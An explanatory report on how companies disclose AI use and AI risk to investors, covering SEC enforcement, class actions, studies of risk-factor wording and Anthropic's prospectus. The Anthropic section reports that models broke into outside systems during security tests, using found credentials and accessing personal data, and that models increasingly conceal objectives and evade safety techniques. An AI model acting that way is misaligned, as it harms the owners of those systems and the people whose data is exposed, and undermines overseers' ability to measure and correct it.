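The SEC issued its order against Presto six days before Gary Gensler, who had campaigned against AI-washing, left as chair. Enforcement against public companies then fell sharply. The agency brought 56 actions against public companies and their subsidiaries in fiscal year 2025, but only four of them after Gensler left. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) counts 122 enforcement actions of all kinds in the first half of 2026, down from 146 a year earlier, though the pace picked up in the second quarter.

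The SEC remains interested in AI, and in February 2025 it created a unit for cyber and emerging technologies that covers AI fraud. But the newer cases involve different conduct from Presto's. In April 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged officers of a company that claimed to sell AI-driven business automation, alleging that they lied about its finances. In September, the SEC brought cases over fake AI stock-trading schemes in which hundreds of small investors lost more than $15 million, according to Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026). These cases protect people from fraudsters but don't show how far a genuine business relies on AI.

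David Woodcock, who became enforcement director in May 2026, told Reuters on October 30 that the SEC was examining AI companies' disclosures. Prentice (2026) reported in *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* that investors were worried about a possible AI bubble and about circular deals, in which AI companies help finance their own customers. Woodcock mainly wanted investors to "know what they're getting into". EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) noted that Reuters did not identify any company under examination. The context suggests that the SEC is at least as concerned with finance as with what happens when a model fails.

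Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports Woodcock's view that SEC lawyers are also looking for companies that "fail to properly disclose their use" of AI. That could include a company that says too little about a model it depends on, which would be a real change. But the phrase could also be another way of describing AI-washing, and the SEC brought none of the cases above against a company only for staying silent.

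### Shareholder suits over AI

Private suits have multiplied. Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that tracks securities class actions with Stanford Law School, counts those related to AI as follows. Quinn Emanuel cites the first three figures, and *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026* (Randall, 2026) reports the last.

| Period | AI-related securities class actions |
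| --- | --- |
| 2023 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 |
| 2025 | 16 |
| First half of 2026 | 15 |

At that pace, investors would file 30 of these suits in 2026. The suits made up only 13% of the main federal and state filings in the first half of the year, but they accounted for $385 billion of the $529 billion in market value that sued companies lost at the end of the periods in dispute. The dollar figure mostly reflects the size of a few technology companies. Two of the 15 suits accounted for two thirds of another Cornerstone measure, the drop from a company's peak value during the disputed period to its value at the end.

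The counts show that an inaccurate statement about AI is now more likely to lead to a lawsuit. They do not separate suits over exaggeration from suits over failure to disclose, and the latter are the ones relevant to hidden dependence on AI.

### Saying too little

AI-washing cases punish a company for claiming to use more AI than it does, not for failing to disclose that it depends on AI. Presto's corrections lowered investors' estimate of how much its AI did, whereas an honest correction from a company with hidden dependence would raise their estimate of its AI's role. A regulator could therefore win every AI-washing case it brings without ever acting against an insurer that uses a model to decide most claims and does not mention the model in its annual report.

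A suit against CVS Health, the American pharmacy and insurance company, comes much closer to this problem. CVS runs Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance plans under the government's health program for older people. According to BLB&G, a law firm that represents investors, investors allege that CVS secretly used algorithms to pick out and reject expensive requests for post-acute care, the care patients need after leaving hospital. BFA (2026), another such firm, says CVS credited its results to factors such as "strong underlying performance". On August 27, 2026, Judge Margaret Garnett refused to dismiss the whole case. Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions* describes the surviving claims as being about what CVS left out.

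CVS attributes both its denials of care and its results to the pandemic's effects on the whole industry. Mealey's *Insurer Says COVID Fallout, Not AI Scheme, Behind Securities’ Class Allegations* (2025) reports that the company also denies having tried to abandon an illicit AI scheme when Medicare changed. If the investors are right on that point, CVS's profits depended on an AI system and suffered when it had to give the system up. The judge has not decided whether they are right.

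After *Macquarie*, investors suing CVS under Rule 10b-5(b) still had to identify a statement by the company that was misleading without the omitted facts about AI. CVS had made one when it explained why it was doing well. Most companies explain their results, so the half-truth rule may reach further than it first appears. But it works best when AI has affected profits enough for management to explain them. It works less well when a mortgage servicer's model wrongly refuses hardship relief to 1,000 borrowers, because that has very little effect on profits.

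### What a claim requires, and what silence saves

Enforcement could still make companies manage their AI better by leading them to check claims before publishing them. Suppose a company wants to write "Our AI handles 95% of orders without human help". A careful lawyer will ask which orders the figure covers, over what dates, and whether "human" includes contractors. The company then has to pull its logs, or start keeping them. Managers can also use the measured rate to monitor the AI. If workers corrected 4% of the AI's orders in March and 12% in June, the AI has probably got worse or the customers have changed.

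In its Presto order, the SEC found that for more than two years the company had no established process for drafting or reviewing its periodic reports, and that no one was formally responsible for their accuracy. That alone violated the rule that public companies must maintain disclosure controls, the procedures that get the right information to the people who write the filings. The SEC also criticized Presto for publishing Hi Auto's performance figures without disclosing that it had not verified them. The order gives companies that rent a model good reason to test the vendor's numbers before repeating them, and such testing is useful whether or not investors read the results.

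An automation rate measures how often nobody stepped in, not how often the system was right, so it can support a claim about automation without showing that the system is safe. A drive-through customer notices a missing burger, but someone wrongly refused a loan by a model may never learn of the mistake. A company that advertises a high rate also has an incentive to discourage its staff from stepping in, which would raise the rate but make the service worse.

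The other way to comply is to delete the statement about automation. An insurer that publishes the share of claims its model decides, say 82%, must measure that share every year and explain any large change. Leaving the figure out saves that work, and since *Macquarie*, writing nothing at all about how it decides claims has also carried the least risk under Rule 10b-5(b).

A company's temptation to stay silent about its AI depends on what it sells. Presto could not have raised money for an AI product without describing the AI, and Nate's investors probably would not have funded an app that relied on a call center. An insurer or a mortgage servicer isn't selling AI, so it loses little by not mentioning its model. Companies that use AI in the background therefore have the most to gain from silence, and their investors are the least likely to know about the dependence. This is the best reason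 to think that AI-washing enforcement, though useful against fraud, may slightly worsen the problem of hidden dependence.

The evidence on either effect is thin. Presto's filings of late 2023 show that an investigation can lead a company to disclose precise figures about suppliers and human labor, but Presto was one company, already in trouble, and it gave those figures under direct pressure. The SEC staff can apply gentler pressure through comment letters. In a guest article on The D&O Diary, Donahue reports that the staff used such letters in 2025 to question companies' statements about AI. In June 2024 the staff also said they would consider whether companies had a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects. Both efforts respond to statements that companies have chosen to make.

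The evidence for the silencing effect is mostly circumstantial. Quinn Emanuel advises companies to take special care with "concrete, verifiable metrics". Companies can follow this advice and still publish numbers, but doing so takes more work than publishing a vague description. While defending a class action over its model, Upstart dropped its specific admission that its models had not been extensively tested in different downturns. Nothing in the public record shows that the lawsuit was the reason. Lawyers do not announce that they have cut an accurate sentence from a draft, so an outsider can usually detect the cut only by comparing one year's filing with the next.

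## AI risk warnings in annual and quarterly reports

Several research groups have used computers to search thousands of company filings for passages about AI. They found that warnings about AI have increased very quickly, while statements about what companies do with AI have increased much more slowly.

### The growth in warnings

The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a material risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023 (*7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*, 2025). It used annual reports (10-Ks) available by August 15, 2025. Fortune (2025) gives a figure of 58% for 2024 and notes that the Board defines AI broadly, so warnings about robots count as well as warnings about chatbots. A later Conference Board release, *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, uses data as of December and raises the 2025 figure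 to 83%. The difference is about 55 companies, some of which may have filed their annual reports in the autumn, after the first count.

In the August count, the companies' most common concern was reputation, at 38%, followed by cybersecurity, at 20%. Only 18 companies described security weaknesses from relying on vendors such as cloud providers, and eight described trouble in adopting the technology, such as high costs. Stanford Law School's *Material by Design* cites a separate count in which the number of S&P 500 companies mentioning AI bias rose from 70 to 146 in a year.

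Warnings are less common when smaller companies are included. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 7,000 American companies and found that 43% mentioned AI in their risk factors for 2024, up from 4% for 2020. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) found that 41.2% of annual reports from companies listed in Britain mentioned an AI risk in 2025, up from 2.8% in 2020.

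Some widely quoted figures count any mention of AI, including boasts. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026), by two consultants at the Brattle Group, gives one such figure. CIO Dive reports another for the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

| Companies | What the researchers counted | Earlier | Latest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
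| S&P 500 (The Conference Board) | AI as a material risk | 12% in 2023 | 83% in 2025 |
| American companies that file 10-Ks (Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues) | AI terms in the risk factors | 4% for 2020 | 43% for 2024 |
| UK-listed companies (Jaworski and Sutton) | Reports that mention an AI risk | 2.8% in 2020 | 41.2% in 2025 |
| S&P 500 (Bloomberg Government) | Any AI term | 55 companies for 2019 | 444 companies for 2024 |
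| Fortune 500 (CIO Dive) | Any mention of AI | 29% in 2022 | 85% |

Most companies filed their reports for 2024 in early 2025, so the 43% for all American companies and the 72% for the S&P 500 come from nearly the same filing season. The gap probably reflects company size and the Board's broader definition.

The rise seems to have continued in 2026. In Britain, 66.4% of the 2026 reports that Jaworski and Sutton had processed mentioned an AI risk, but they had processed only 339, so the full-year figure could be quite different. According to *AI won't stay in its risk category* (Raman Jones, 2026), JP Morgan, the largest American bank, gave AI its own risk factor for the first time.

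### Companies that warn about AI without describing its use

The American study covers almost every company that files a 10-K. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues at Maastricht University searched more than 30,000 filings for terms such as "machine learning", "chatbot" and "computer vision", and found over 110,000 matches in about 50,700 different sentences. They read a random sample of 385 matches and found two that had nothing to do with AI. They estimate that at least 98.78% of all the matches relate to AI.

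That check does not measure how many AI passages the search missed. A company that warned only about its "models", as Onity does in its line on model risk, would not appear in the count, even if its models decided thousands of cases a day.

The researchers then compared two parts of each 10-K, the description of the business and the risk factors. For 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in their business description, and 7% did the reverse. The other two figures below follow from the researchers' totals.

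| Share of companies, 2024 | AI in the business description | No AI in the business description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI in the risk factors | About 17% | 26% |
| No AI in the risk factors | 7% | About 50% |

About six in ten of the companies that warned investors about AI did not mention it in their business descriptions. In banking and real estate, few companies mentioned AI as part of their business, but many more warned about it. Bloomberg Government found that S&P 500 companies discussed AI mostly in their business descriptions until 2022, but mostly in their risk factors by 2024.

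Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think these companies probably don't see AI as central to their business. They also suggest that the SEC's campaign against AI-washing may have made companies warier of describing AI as part of what they do. Either could be right, and a bank might have other reasons. It might use a model to approve loans and consider that too routine to describe. It might use no AI but worry that criminals will use it to imitate customers' voices. Or its lawyers might have copied the warning from another bank. Only the first of these banks depends on AI, but an investor who reads "AI could harm our business" cannot tell which kind of bank wrote it.

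One warning in the study is clearly of the second kind, about other people's AI. Baker Hughes, an energy technology company, expects more cyberattacks because attackers have better tools, including AI. That warning may be accurate and useful. Cybersecurity was also the second most common subject in the British reports, appearing in 25.7% of all reports in 2025, and companies there often cited phishing and fraud by people using AI. A count of "AI risks" therefore partly measures companies' concern about criminals who use AI.

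### How specific the warnings are

The Maastricht group read the AI warnings of 50 companies for 2024: 20 chosen at random, the 10 largest technology companies, and 20 that had just warned about AI for the first time without mentioning it in their business description. Two researchers labelled 444 sentences. They agreed on 82% to 95.5% of them, depending on the category, and settled their differences by discussion.

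Legal risks, such as the cost of complying with new AI laws, were the most common. Competitive risks came next, mostly the fear of falling behind rivals. A company can face both kinds of risk without using any AI. Companies outside the technology industry cited risks from the technology's limits, such as bias and unreliability, more often than technology companies did. The largest technology companies tended to blame possible harm on other people's misuse or faulty data, and wrote about their own systems' weaknesses in general or hypothetical terms.

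A few companies were more forthcoming. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment fund, said that neither its manager nor the companies it owns "can fully validate" how AI systems turn inputs into outputs. Cognizant, a technology services company, warned that testing AI for accuracy and bias could cost enough to reduce its profit margins. But neither passage identifies a particular system or the work it does.

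The Maastricht researchers found boilerplate in all three groups of companies but did not measure how much. Jaworski and Sutton tried to measure it by having a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rate passages from 9,821 British annual reports as boilerplate, moderate or substantive. A boilerplate passage could appear unchanged in almost any report. A moderate passage identifies an area of risk, such as compliance with AI regulation, but gives no mechanism or remedy. A substantive passage explains how the harm would happen and gives concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Their example of a substantive passage describes a company that has set aside £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the EU's AI law by a stated date.

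In 2025, 4.3% of all reports were rated substantive on AI risk, or about one in ten of those with an AI warning. This slightly undercounts reports with substantive warnings, because each report received the rating that most of its passages had. A report with three boilerplate paragraphs and one substantive one would count as boilerplate. The ratings also come from a model whose other labels one person checked on 474 passages. The model identified nearly all the passages about AI risk in that sample, but about one in five of the passages it labelled as risks were not. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but the error would have to be very large for substantive warnings to be common.

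British companies have less excuse than American ones for boilerplate risk warnings, because official guidance, though not mandatory, calls for descriptions of risks specific to the company.

*The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on dependence. It separates statements that a company is using AI from everything else the company writes about AI. Karasan collected 26,279 passages about AI from about 33,000 annual, quarterly and event reports filed between 2017 and 2025 by companies that were in the S&P 500 at some point in those years. A passage counts as operational if the company names an AI technology, states what it does with the technology, and makes clear that it already uses it. For example, "We use machine learning to route customer requests" qualifies, but a plan to build such a system doesn't.

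| | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI passages per 100 filings, with the first period set at 100 | 100 | About 630 |
| Of those, passages on AI in actual use | About 26 | About 85 |
| Share on AI in actual use | 25.76% | 13.45% |

Companies described their actual use of AI more than three times as often as before. But about 89% of the added passages covered something else, mostly general discussion rather than plans or pilot projects. Karasan calls this dilution. An investor who reads everything a company files about AI now learns more about how the company uses it than in 2020, but has to read about twice as many passages to find each relevant one.

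A language model first classified the passages, and Karasan then corrected the totals using 1,000 passages that a person had labelled, so any consistent mistakes by that person would affect the corrected totals. The drop also appears within individual industries and in annual reports alone, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of the sample.

Even the operational category requires little detail. The sentence "We use machine learning in underwriting" would qualify, although it doesn't indicate how many applications the model decides.

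### What happens in filings after an AI incident

A general warning would matter less if companies disclosed the failures that occurred. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) tests whether they do by taking incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI, and looking for each one in the filings of the company concerned.

The database had 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026. Many involved private companies, foreign companies, or people and organizations that the researchers could not identify. That left 307 incidents at 21 companies listed in the United States. For each incident, the researchers searched the company's 8-Ks, 10-Ks and 10-Qs from the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

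| Most specific disclosure within 12 months | Incidents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The filing identifies the incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| The filing reports a resulting lawsuit or investigation but does not identify the incident | 3 | 1.0% |
| A general warning covers both the type of technology and the type of harm | 84 | 27.4% |
| A general warning covers only one of the two | 194 | 63.2% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

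Suppose a car's driver-assistance software causes a crash. If the manufacturer warns in its next annual report that driver-assistance systems may injure people, the warning covers both the technology and the harm. If the manufacturer mentions only that such systems face uncertain regulation, the warning covers the technology but not the harm. In either case, a shareholder who read only the filings would not know that a crash had happened.

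Four companies account for all seven incidents in the top two rows. Zillow reported the write-down on its houses, and General Motors reported a $478 million charge from restructuring Cruise, its robotaxi business. General Motors, Meta and Tesla disclosed most of the others in sections on lawsuits and investigations. The top two rows include none of the combined 121 incidents involving Alphabet and Microsoft, and none of the 57 incidents in which generative AI made an error.

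Seven is an upper bound, and the total could be as low as five. A second coder, who classified a sample of the incidents, disagreed with the first about all three in the middle group, which are known only through a lawsuit or investigation. On review, the researchers moved one of the three up to the first row and conceded that the other two might belong further down.

They may also have missed some disclosures. To check, they read all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents without a specific disclosure and found none. With a sample of 40, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%. At that rate, they would have missed about 22 disclosures across all 300 such incidents, and more than nine in ten incidents would still have none.

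The study does not show that any of these companies broke the law, or even that any incident was material. Alphabet earns more than $100 billion a year, so a $100 million incident would cost it about 0.1% of its profit, and a chatbot's false answer usually costs it far less. Under the tests in *TSC* and *Basic*, a company of that size could lawfully leave out nearly everything in the database. The seven cases fit this explanation, because most had already produced a large charge in the accounts or a formal legal proceeding.

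It is unclear whether companies are more likely to disclose the worse harms. Companies disclosed two of the 42 severe incidents in their filings and four of the 215 limited ones. With so few cases, the researchers had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting even a threefold difference.

The sample leaves out much of what matters for AI dependence. The database relies on media reports, and four technology companies account for more than three quarters of the matched incidents. If a mortgage servicer's software misread pay slips for a year, the error would probably never enter the database, because nobody outside the company would know about it. The researchers also excluded earnings calls, where Upstart's executives explained that their model had overreacted. They did not check when each company wrote its general warning, so the 278 incidents with such a warning are not evidence that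 any company added vague language in response to an incident.

### Event reports and staff letters

Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025) describes a collection of 7,856 AI-related 8-Ks that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. Nearly all of them were about business: agreements to license models or buy computing power, partnerships, and financial results. Risks and safety measures rarely featured, though a reader might expect an 8-K to give prompt news of a failure. However, the researchers had sorted the filings by subject heading and had not yet analyzed the full text.

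Many companies reported AI news under Item 8.01, a voluntary heading for anything they think investors might want to know. The Council takes this as a sign that companies are unsure where AI news belongs. It may also mean that they are choosing what to announce, since a company has much more reason to file a voluntary report about a new partnership with an AI developer than about a model that mispriced loans.

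The largest technology companies filed few of the reports in the collection. Amazon filed 14, Meta 12, Nvidia 11, Microsoft 10 and Alphabet nine, together less than 1% of the total. Few single events are material to companies this large. For example, a contract that would transform a small software company is routine for Microsoft.

SEC staff can ask for the missing detail when they review a filing. According to the Council, their letters to companies about AI consistently requested more specifics. The Council does not trace what the companies changed in reply, and research on cybersecurity disclosure suggests some caution about the likely effect. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, who reviewed that research, report that companies wrote more about cyber risks after the SEC issued guidance, but that scholars still disagree about whether the quality improved.

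A company can also respond to a letter without explaining its warning. Suppose the staff ask a lender what it means by "errors in our AI systems could harm our results". The lender could state which decisions its model makes and how many. But it could instead reply that its use of AI is not material and delete the sentence, or add two more sentences about regulation and cyberattacks that don't answer the question.

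### Why general wording is a sensible choice for a company

A lender might warn investors, "Our AI systems may produce inaccurate results, which could harm our business." An investor would find this warning far more useful: "Last year our model misread the income of 2% of applicants, and we have no other system that could replace it within a month."

The first warning takes little effort to write and needs no data. It can also help protect the lender if a forecast goes wrong. The second requires someone to measure the error rate every year. It gives plaintiffs a figure to quote and may prompt the consumer-protection regulator to contact the lender. Competitors would learn that the lender has a problem with its document reader, and the model's supplier would learn that the lender can't easily switch, just before they negotiate a new price. Investors would understand the lender a little better,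 which might either lower or increase its cost of raising money.

The National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) calls the drafting of risk factors "inherently defensive". Companies also copy each other. Once most banks have an AI warning, a bank without one looks careless, and the safest text to add is whatever the other banks used. This may partly explain why the share of S&P 500 companies with such a warning rose from 12% to 83% in two years, since their dependence on AI can hardly have grown sevenfold in that time.

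Companies would be expected to disclose more than this even without a rule, according to a well-known argument that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out in 1981. Suppose three lenders have models with error rates of 1%, 3% and 5%, and investors know the three rates but not which lender has which. If all three keep quiet, investors assume the average, 3%, for each. The best lender gains by publishing its 1%. Investors now assume that the other two average 4%, so the middle lender gains by publishing its 3%. Investors can then infer that the remaining lender's rate is 5%, even if it publishes nothing.

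In practice this chain breaks easily, and Chincholikar and Chawla cite several reasons economists have found. Publishing may give away secrets worth more than the gain in the share price. Managers may fear for their reputation. And, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985, investors may not know whether the company has the information. This last reason applies particularly well to AI. Investors can't tell a lender that has measured a 5% error rate and kept it quiet from one that has never measured its errors, so they can't punish the first without also punishing the second. They could also compare lenders' error rates only if the lenders measured errors in the same way, and there is no standard method. Presto's 95% "non-intervention" rate is an example of what can go wrong when each company invents its own.

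General warnings may not protect a company's forecasts, because the legal safe harbor requires meaningful warnings and courts have refused to accept pure boilerplate. A company that wants protection for a particular forecast therefore has some reason to specify what could make it wrong. This helps investors in a company such as Upstart, whose revenue forecast depends on its AI model, but does little for investors in a company that makes no forecasts about AI.

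### Warning of a risk that has already happened

Warning that an event could happen is legally riskier for a company once the event has happened. In 2018, Google discovered a software flaw that had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of people on its social network, Google+. Its parent, Alphabet, had warned in its annual report that such problems could harm the business. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed and did not mention the flaw. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit appeals court let shareholders sue over those reports, because a warning about what "could" happen may mislead investors when the company knows it has already happened. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

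The same court went further in a 2023 case against Facebook, now Meta. Facebook had warned that outsiders might gain improper access to users' data. The shareholders alleged that Facebook already knew Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had done so. Facebook answered that the episode had not yet hurt its business when it wrote the warning. The court held that the warning could still mislead, because Facebook had presented the misuse of data itself as only a possibility. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question, so the ruling stands.

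Other courts are less demanding. In 2015 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three other states, rejected a suit against Yum! Brands, the owner of KFC. Shareholders complained that Yum had described food-safety problems as a possibility when chicken from some of its Chinese suppliers had already failed tests. The judges thought a reasonable investor would be unlikely to infer anything about a company's present operations from a warning about future harm. Upstart's two class actions are in federal courts in Ohio and California, which might treat the same sentence about its models differently.

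These rulings are awkward to apply to AI, because an AI system in regular use makes some mistakes every day. Read literally, the warning "our models may make errors" always describes something that has already happened. No sensible court would treat every misread document as fraud. The investor would have to show that the errors were large enough to matter and that managers knew about them, and both are much harder to prove for a gradual decline in accuracy than for a single data leak.

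A company can also easily satisfy the courts by replacing "our models may make errors" with "our models have made errors and may do so again". The new sentence is true, but investors still don't learn how many errors there were or who suffered from them.

Most of the incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla studied would be a weak basis for a lawsuit of this kind, because they come from news reports and the company could argue that investors already knew about them. The rulings matter more for failures that only the company knows about, such as a servicer's internal finding that its software had wrongly refused relief to borrowers. But someone has to uncover such a finding before anyone can sue, and the effect on the company has to be material.

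### Whether specific warnings inform investors

Research from before the AI boom suggests that investors pay attention to risk factors, especially specific ones. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measured how much of each company's risk section consisted of concrete details such as names, places, dates and amounts of money. Share prices reacted more strongly when companies filed more specific sections, and analysts seemed better able to judge how risky those companies were.

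Campbell and colleagues (2014) found that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them and that investors took the information into account. This gives the current system some support, since it means that risk factors as a whole carry some information. Kravet and Muslu (2013) found that trading became more volatile, and analysts' forecasts more varied, after companies added risk disclosures. However, the link was weaker for company-specific changes than for industry-wide ones, as one would expect if much of the text is boilerplate.

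AI warnings may be less informative than the risk factors in those studies because so many companies added them at about the same time. Investors could learn something about a company from the presence of a warning when only 12% of the S&P 500 had one, but now that 83% do, almost all the useful information has to come from the details.

Wang, Kannan and Ulmer (2013) compared what companies wrote about cybersecurity risks with the breaches they later reported. Companies that described what they were doing to reduce the risks were less likely to report a breach than those that only described the danger, probably because companies with good security have more to describe. An investor could therefore treat a detailed account of how a company tests its AI as a mildly good sign, but the study gives little reason to think that requiring a careless company to write such an account would make its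 AI safer.

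## Anthropic's prospectus: an AI developer describes its own risks

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, sells little but AI, unlike most companies that warn investors about it. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages, or 28%, of the Form S-1 that Anthropic filed on October 26, 2026. A few months earlier, SpaceX, which develops AI models as well as rockets, had used 38 of the more than 250 pages in its prospectus for risk factors, or at most 15%.

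Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's risk factors at 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, and 15,600 for Meta. At 250 words a minute, an investor would need more than four and a half hours to read Anthropic's. Quantinuum's risk factors are about three times as long as Meta's, but its computers are probably not three times as dangerous as Meta's products, so length is a poor guide to danger.

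Investors bought the shares despite the warnings. On November 10, Anthropic proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026). Eight days later, it sold 980 million at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). The shares closed at just over $97 on November 19, their first day of trading and a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The sale raised $81 billion, the most of any initial public offering on record.

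### From general warnings to inside information

In its most quoted warning, Anthropic writes that people "within our organization" and outside it have raised concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is one of the least informative warnings in the prospectus, because any of Anthropic's rivals could print it. It also gives no probability, although Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that chief executive Dario Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Anthropic also warns that an accident with another developer's AI could cause a public backlash against the whole industry, which is true but applies equally to everyone in it.

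Other warnings draw on Anthropic's own experience. The company concedes that its safeguards against misuse "are incomplete" and that people have already got around them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Anthropic also discloses that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information.

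Chincholikar and Chawla found that companies rarely put such episodes in their filings, but Anthropic had already announced the break-ins by early September. In the prospectus, it adds that it found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. But in its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The two accounts are compatible, but an investor who read only the reassurance in the prospectus would miss that judgement.

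Anthropic also warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Alignment here means how well a model's behavior matches what its developers intend. Anthropic explains why this decline could happen, which boilerplate does not do, but it does not indicate how well it can measure alignment now.

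The most informative safety warning came a week after the first filing, in an amendment of November 2. Anthropic disclosed that, based on its internal estimates and expectations for future models, it may "imminently" reach a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for matching safety measures to what its models can do. The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Meeting it would trigger extra safety rules, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

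| Disclosure | Could a rival print it unchanged? | What it added to the public record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI could pose existential risks | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Safeguards are incomplete, and people have got around them | Probably | Little |
| Four models broke into outside systems | No | Little, because Anthropic had announced the incidents |
| Anthropic may soon reach its threshold for AI-accelerated progress | No | The direction of an internal forecast |
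| Short-term computing cost $5.0 billion in one quarter | No | A figure from the company's accounts |

An outsider could have guessed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but could not have known that the company's own estimates put it close to the threshold. Anthropic may have added the sentence because of the strict liability for omissions from a prospectus. The amendment was mainly meant to add third-quarter accounts, and nothing public shows whether the estimates had changed during the week or whether a lawyer or the SEC's staff had asked for the sentence.

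### Claude's work inside Anthropic

Anthropic depends on Claude, which it uses itself, and on the computing power it buys to run Claude. Its customers also depend on Claude.

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's report on the filing. Few companies give investors a number like this for any AI system. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* had reported the 80% figure in June, and The Decoder had also reported a share above 90% before the filing. By repeating such a figure in a prospectus, Anthropic accepted much stricter liability for getting it wrong.

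The share of code is still an imperfect measure of dependence, because it does not show how well the engineers could manage without Claude. Infobae also reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. If Claude disappeared and engineers went back to their 2024 pace, Anthropic would lose 98% of its code output. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called an earlier, eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". If the true gain were threefold, losing Claude would cut engineers' productivity by two thirds. Either loss would be severe, but the company could recover much faster from the smaller one.

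Anthropic is more worried about a model that keeps running but does its job badly or works against the company than about one that stops working, which is easy to notice. It warns that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". Misaligned behavior could undermine that research or introduce weaknesses into the training of the next model.

By June, an automated Claude reviewer was also checking every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them. All of those bugs had passed the checks in place at the time, so catching a third would have been an improvement. But a writer and a reviewer built on similar models may share blind spots. If both wrongly treat a certain kind of code as harmless, the reviewer won't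 catch the bugs in it. People could catch what both miss, but The Decoder reports that human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

A lender can check its model's decisions against borrowers' repayments, which the model does not control. Anthropic has fewer such independent checks for safety research, where an error may have no visible result until much later.

The company does not plan to reduce this reliance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Anthropic also warns that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Investors can therefore see that the dependence is deliberate and that the company expects it to be risky. Onity and Rocket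 disclosed much less about AI in their operations, though Anthropic could hardly have described its business without discussing its dependence on AI.

### Computing suppliers

The prospectus gives far more figures on Anthropic's dependence on suppliers. In the third quarter of 2026, the company had revenue of $16.96 billion but an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It attributed the loss mainly to a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations and $5.0 billion spent on computing under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones.

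If long contracts had cut the cost of the same computing by a fifth, Anthropic would have saved $1 billion and reported an operating profit of more than $400 million. The extra cost of buying computing at short notice could therefore have been enough to determine whether the quarter showed a profit. Mills notes that Anthropic admits it has underestimated its computing needs in the past.

Anthropic has since protected itself against a shortage of computing power by taking on the risk of having too much. Its purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, though the payments are spread over many years. The part owed to Google's cloud business rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the October filing and its amendment. Customers, however, can cut their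 use of Claude fairly quickly. Anthropic warns that missing some obligations could put it in default on others, and that it could then lose access to the computers.

According to InterCapital, an investment firm, SpaceX disclosed in its May 2026 prospectus that Anthropic was paying it $1.25 billion a month for computing, under a contract running to May 2029 that either side could end on 90 days' notice. Five months later, Anthropic listed SpaceX, which is also a competitor, among the large customers on which it relies. If SpaceX ended the contract, Anthropic would have 90 days to replace computing that costs it $15 billion a year, possibly at short-term prices.

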